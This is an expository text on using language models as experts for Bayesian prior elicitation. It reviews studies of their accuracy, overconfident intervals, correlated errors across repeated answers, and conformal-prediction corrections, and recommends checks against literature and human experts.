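The experts in the motor neurone study also disagreed strongly on one question, about how often the new test would be positive in patients whose standard test stayed negative. One expert was vague, one favoured values below a half and one favoured values above it. After discussion, the group agreed on a single, narrower prior that looked much like one of the original three. They may have learned from each other, or two of them may have given way. Running the analysis under the three original priors as well as the agreed one would show whether the choice of prior changes the results.

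## What happens when a language model is the expert?

Bringing several specialists together for a day is expensive, and many analysts never manage it. Some now put their questions to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, which returns answers within seconds and at little cost. An analyst can also ask the same question a hundred times without showing the model its earlier answers, whereas a person would remember theirs. This makes the spread of the answers easy to measure, but the spread is a poor guide to how wrong they are.

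In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) wanted to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. Labels accumulated slowly because a professional had to analyse a urine sample for each one. They asked a language model for the mean and standard deviation of each sensor reading's effect, using 100 rewordings of the request, and mixed the answers into one prior. With this prior, their predictions reached the same peak accuracy 220 days earlier in the study than with a vague prior. The data were private, so the model could not have memorised them.

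A model's prior can look sensible but be poorly judged. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model converted a description of someone "quite confident" in a belief about a coin into a beta prior with α = β = 5. That prior is centred on 0.5, but its 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 0.79, which is very wide for someone "quite confident".

### Does the model's prior improve predictions?

In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) tested the practice on regressions, in which an outcome such as a house price depends on a weighted sum of features such as floor area. They standardised the data, so each weight, or coefficient, is the number of standard deviations the outcome changes by when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

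They used a fixed prompt to cast the model as an expert statistician, describe the data and features, and ask for a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for each coefficient. They collected three answers per dataset from Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model made by Anthropic, and three from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model. They used only Gemini for the New York data and for most of the follow-up tests.

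They compared the resulting priors with several centred on zero. One was vague, with a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient. Others let the data set the width, either a single width for all coefficients or a separate one for each. They fitted every prior to 100 random samples of each size and measured the prediction error on the remaining data. An error of 1 is roughly what one would get by always predicting the average:

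| Data | Sample size | Best prior centred on zero | Model's means and standard deviations | Model's means, width set by the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, simulated outcomes | 20 | 0.714 | 0.691 | 0.708 |
| | 50 | 0.580 | 0.583 | 0.599 |
| Diabetes progression | 20 | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| | 50 | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.766 |
| New York house sales, 2026 | 20 | 1.074 | 1.011 | 1.019 |
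| | 50 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.870 |
| California housing, real outcomes | 20 | 1.726 | 2.162 | 2.171 |
| | 50 | 1.673 | 1.898 | 1.925 |

The clearest gain was for New York, where the model's prior reduced the error by 5.8% with 20 sales and 2.2% with 50, but gave no gain with 100. On the real California data, the model's prior did much worse because of a few extreme test points. Among test points within the range of the training data, it had the lowest error of the priors compared, at 0.686 against 0.705 for the best prior centred on zero.

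The apparent benefit of the language model's prior depends heavily on which prior it is compared with. With 20 patients in the diabetes data, the model's prior gives 13% lower error than the vague prior, but less than 1% lower error than the best prior centred on zero. Most of the apparent benefit there came from using a narrower prior, which doesn't require a language model. Capstick and colleagues mainly compared the model's prior with a vague one, so their results probably overstate how much the model's knowledge contributed.

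Zou and Liu then tried Gemini on 18 further problems, chosen by rules they had written in advance. With 20 observations, Gemini's prior did better than the best prior centred on zero on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. On eight the difference was under 4% either way, and on four Gemini's prior was worse, by 9% to 57%. Two of those four used synthetic data whose descriptions didn't match how the data had been generated, so Gemini had little chance of doing well on them.

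### Letting the data set the width

The models' stated standard deviations were unreliable. Claude's 95% intervals contained all ten coefficients in the diabetes data but only four of ten in a breast cancer dataset, where Gemini's contained one.

Zou and Liu therefore also tried keeping the model's means and letting the data choose the width. If the features are uncorrelated, the calculation is short:

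prior variance = average squared gap − σ²/n

The gap is the distance between the model's mean for a coefficient and the estimate from the data. Chance alone would contribute σ²/n to the squared gap, which is 0.025 with 20 observations and a noise variance of 0.5. If the average squared gap is 0.065, subtracting 0.025 leaves a prior variance of 0.04, and the posterior means lie 62% of the way from the model's means to the estimates from the data. If the average squared gap is 0.025 or less, the prior variance is zero and the posterior means stay at the model's means.

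This limits the damage from a bad prior. In a test with randomly generated coefficients, which no expert could have known, Claude's original prior increased the prediction loss by 15% compared with the vague prior. Letting the data set the prior's width reduced the increase to 4%. Mixing Claude's prior with a vague one, weighted by how well each predicted the data, reduced it to under 2%. The vague prior was close to ideal in this test. Compared with a wider vague prior, only Claude's original prior increased the loss.

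But a width chosen this way represents uncertainty poorly. With 20 observations, the resulting 90% posterior intervals contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients, while those from the vague prior contained at least 90%. The width also comes from the same data later used to update the prior, so it doesn't describe what anyone knew beforehand.

### Why twenty answers are no better than one

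Suppose a model gives three answers for a coefficient, with means of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.15 each. Zou and Liu compare two ways to combine such answers. Moment matching averages the means and adds the variance between them to the average stated variance. This gives a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The logarithmic pool, which multiplies the density curves, gives the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.09 if each answer has a weight of one. With 20 such answers, the standard deviation would be 0.03.

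The pool is correct if the answers have independent errors, but these errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the prompt and the two companies' models. By the earlier formula for repeated answers from one person, averaging 20 answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 removes less than 5% of the error variance. In practice, the average of 20 Gemini answers was no closer to the true coefficients than a single answer. The pool's intervals still narrowed as answers were added. On the diabetes data, the share of coefficients inside its 90% intervals fell from 76% with one answer to 10% with 20.

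Many of the shared errors arose because the models' answers resembled coefficients from regressions on one feature at a time, while the task required each feature's coefficient with the others held fixed. Suppose floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.8, and the price depends only on floor area, with a coefficient of 0.5. A regression on rooms alone gives a coefficient of 0.4, but the correct coefficient for rooms with floor area held fixed is zero. Zou and Liu gave Gemini all the correlations and asked explicitly for effects with the other features held fixed, but this barely helped.

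### Recall or reasoning?

A model may have seen the answer in training. The older datasets appear in many tutorials, often with the signs of the coefficients. Zou and Liu's first control replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the description. Claude then returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time, and Gemini's means were at or near zero. So the useful information came from the names, but the control doesn't show whether the models reasoned from them or remembered published results.

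The New York sales took place after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised them. They could still have learned the general relationship between size and price from older sales, as a human estate agent would. For a harder test, Zou and Liu generated data from three formulas, including one for the pressure drop in a pipe, and described the setting to Gemini without giving it the formula. Gemini gave every relevant coefficient the right sign and every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but the sizes were often far off. This is decent evidence of some reasoning about which features matter and in which direction.

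To limit recall, *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models about quantities defined by random combinations of conditions, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Across 178 such quantities, the models' priors were about as accurate as an estimate from five observations. Changing the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), the system prompt or the form of the question made little difference.

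### How often do stated intervals contain the truth?

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions, 100 each from a dataset on personality traits, two on health statistics and one on the US job market. One question was what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. Each answer had to contain an estimate and a 95% interval.

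The intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings, which is even worse than the students did in Alpert and Raiffa's experiments. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the truth 43% of the time, compared with 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Nine of the models could also do more or less reasoning before answering. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more of it, but missing answers complicate the comparison:

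| Model | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort | Unusable answers, low effort | Unusable answers, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 91% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 6% | 24% | 89% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 improved substantially with more reasoning. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner usually ran out of its allowance before answering, and the few questions it did answer were probably easy, which may be why it seems to get worse with more reasoning. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are out of date.

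The wording of the prompts may explain part of the overconfidence. At least some prompts used the term "95% confidence interval", which for a survey of thousands of people normally refers to the small sampling error. Under that reading, a model would give a very narrow interval even if it had little information about Germans. Renda and colleagues instructed their models to express uncertainty about the population figure itself. On health and job-market data from two of the same sources, more than 80% of the true values fell within two standard deviations of the best models' means. This is below 95% but far above 44%, even though the models were older. The questions also differed in other ways, so a direct test of the wording would be useful.

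Models also respond weakly to the requested level of confidence. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o mini's 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained the true answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time, respectively. An analyst therefore can't get a wider prior just by asking for a higher percentage.

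Overconfidence is also common when language models suggest priors for regression coefficients. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler and Hellton (2025) asked three models for priors on heart disease risk and concrete strength. The moderately informative priors were often too narrow to agree with the data.

### Correcting the intervals with conformal prediction

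Conformal prediction widens a model's intervals according to its errors on questions with known answers. Hobor and colleagues used this version:

1. For each calibration question, divide the error of the model's estimate by the width of its stated interval.
2. Find a value q that about 95% of these ratios don't exceed.
3. For a new question, report the estimate plus or minus q times the width of the stated interval.

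This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, but it made the intervals much wider. Suppose a model estimates 30%, with an interval from 27% to 33%, which is 6 points wide. Typically, q was between 2 and 5. The corrected interval runs from 18% to 42% if q is 2, and from 0% to 60% if q is 5. Hobor and colleagues describe this as expanding the intervals two to five times, but their formula extends the interval by q full widths on each side of the estimate, so the new intervals are four to ten times as wide.

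The method also needs more calibration questions than the minimum of 15 they recommend. With n questions, q is the kth smallest ratio, where k is 0.95 × (n + 1) rounded up. With 15 questions, k is 16, but there are only 15 ratios. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 questions. Even with 30 questions, k is 30, so q is the largest ratio and a single bad miss determines it.

That guarantee holds only if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, roughly as if someone had drawn them all at random from the same pool. It also applies only to the average over many questions, not to each one. An analyst who needs a prior for a new drug will rarely have 19 similar drugs with known effects, and finding good seed questions for human experts is difficult in much the same way.

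### Do repeated answers form a family of plausible priors?

Repeated answers from a model differ in kind from a human expert's family of priors. Each answer in Zou and Liu's audit gave a mean and standard deviation for a normal distribution, which is already a complete prior. The answers vary because the model's output is partly random, and they don't include distributions of other shapes that would fit the same mean and standard deviation.

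The collection is also far too narrow. On the simulated California data, the answers typically differed from each other by about 0.05 per coefficient, while their typical error was about 0.4. The analyst can partly control the spread, because a lower temperature makes the answers more alike.

In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) used the spread of 50 answers as the width of the prior. For four of the eleven features in a housing dataset, one model returned the same coefficient all 50 times. The estimated variance was zero, which would fix those coefficients almost regardless of the data. To decide how strongly to apply each prior, they used cross-validation, which tests predictions on held-out parts of the training data. The priors improved predictions for a new population on four of five datasets, by up to 7.9%. Some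 of the knowledge in the priors came from the researchers, because their prompts included hints about the coefficients' expected signs.

Epstein and colleagues have a more hopeful theory that each answer reflects a random slice of a wider distribution within the model. If so, asking for many intervals and taking their extremes would recover the tails that each answer leaves out. But this would at best reveal the model's full distribution, which could still be centred in the wrong place.

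Varying the prompt and the model gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Across 20 rewordings of the New York prompt, the total distance between Gemini's means and the true coefficients ranged from 0.45 to 1.22. On the breast cancer data, Claude's prior improved predictions and Gemini's made them worse. Langseth and colleagues found that the differences between priors from 12 model variants exceeded the average benefit of using one. If such priors lead to different conclusions, the analyst shouldn't rely on any single one. Agreement among them is only weak evidence, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

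When an analyst shows a language model a fitted prior and asks whether it looks right, the reply is harder to interpret than a human expert's. Capstick and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo predict outcomes directly and worked out which coefficients its predictions implied. These differed from the priors it had stated and were mostly closer to zero. When they added data to the prompt, its predictions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires on one dataset but not on another. A person and a model can both revise their answers when shown such a conflict, but the model's revision does not carry over to the next fresh query. Newer models may be more consistent, but their answers could still share an error.

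The analyst therefore needs something outside the model to check its priors against. Published results are one option, and *Distribird* (2026) describes software that searches the literature, fits a prior to what it finds and records the source of each number. But in a small test by Hobor and colleagues, access to web search made estimates worse overall.

Another option is to involve a human expert. In a specialised task in *HapBO* (2026), a search for the best settings did no better with a language model's prior than without one. After a human expert added one informative sentence to the prompt, the search needed less than half as many trials to reach the same performance. An expert with little time could also review priors from several models and prompts and reject the implausible ones. The remaining priors would be closer to a family in the original sense.
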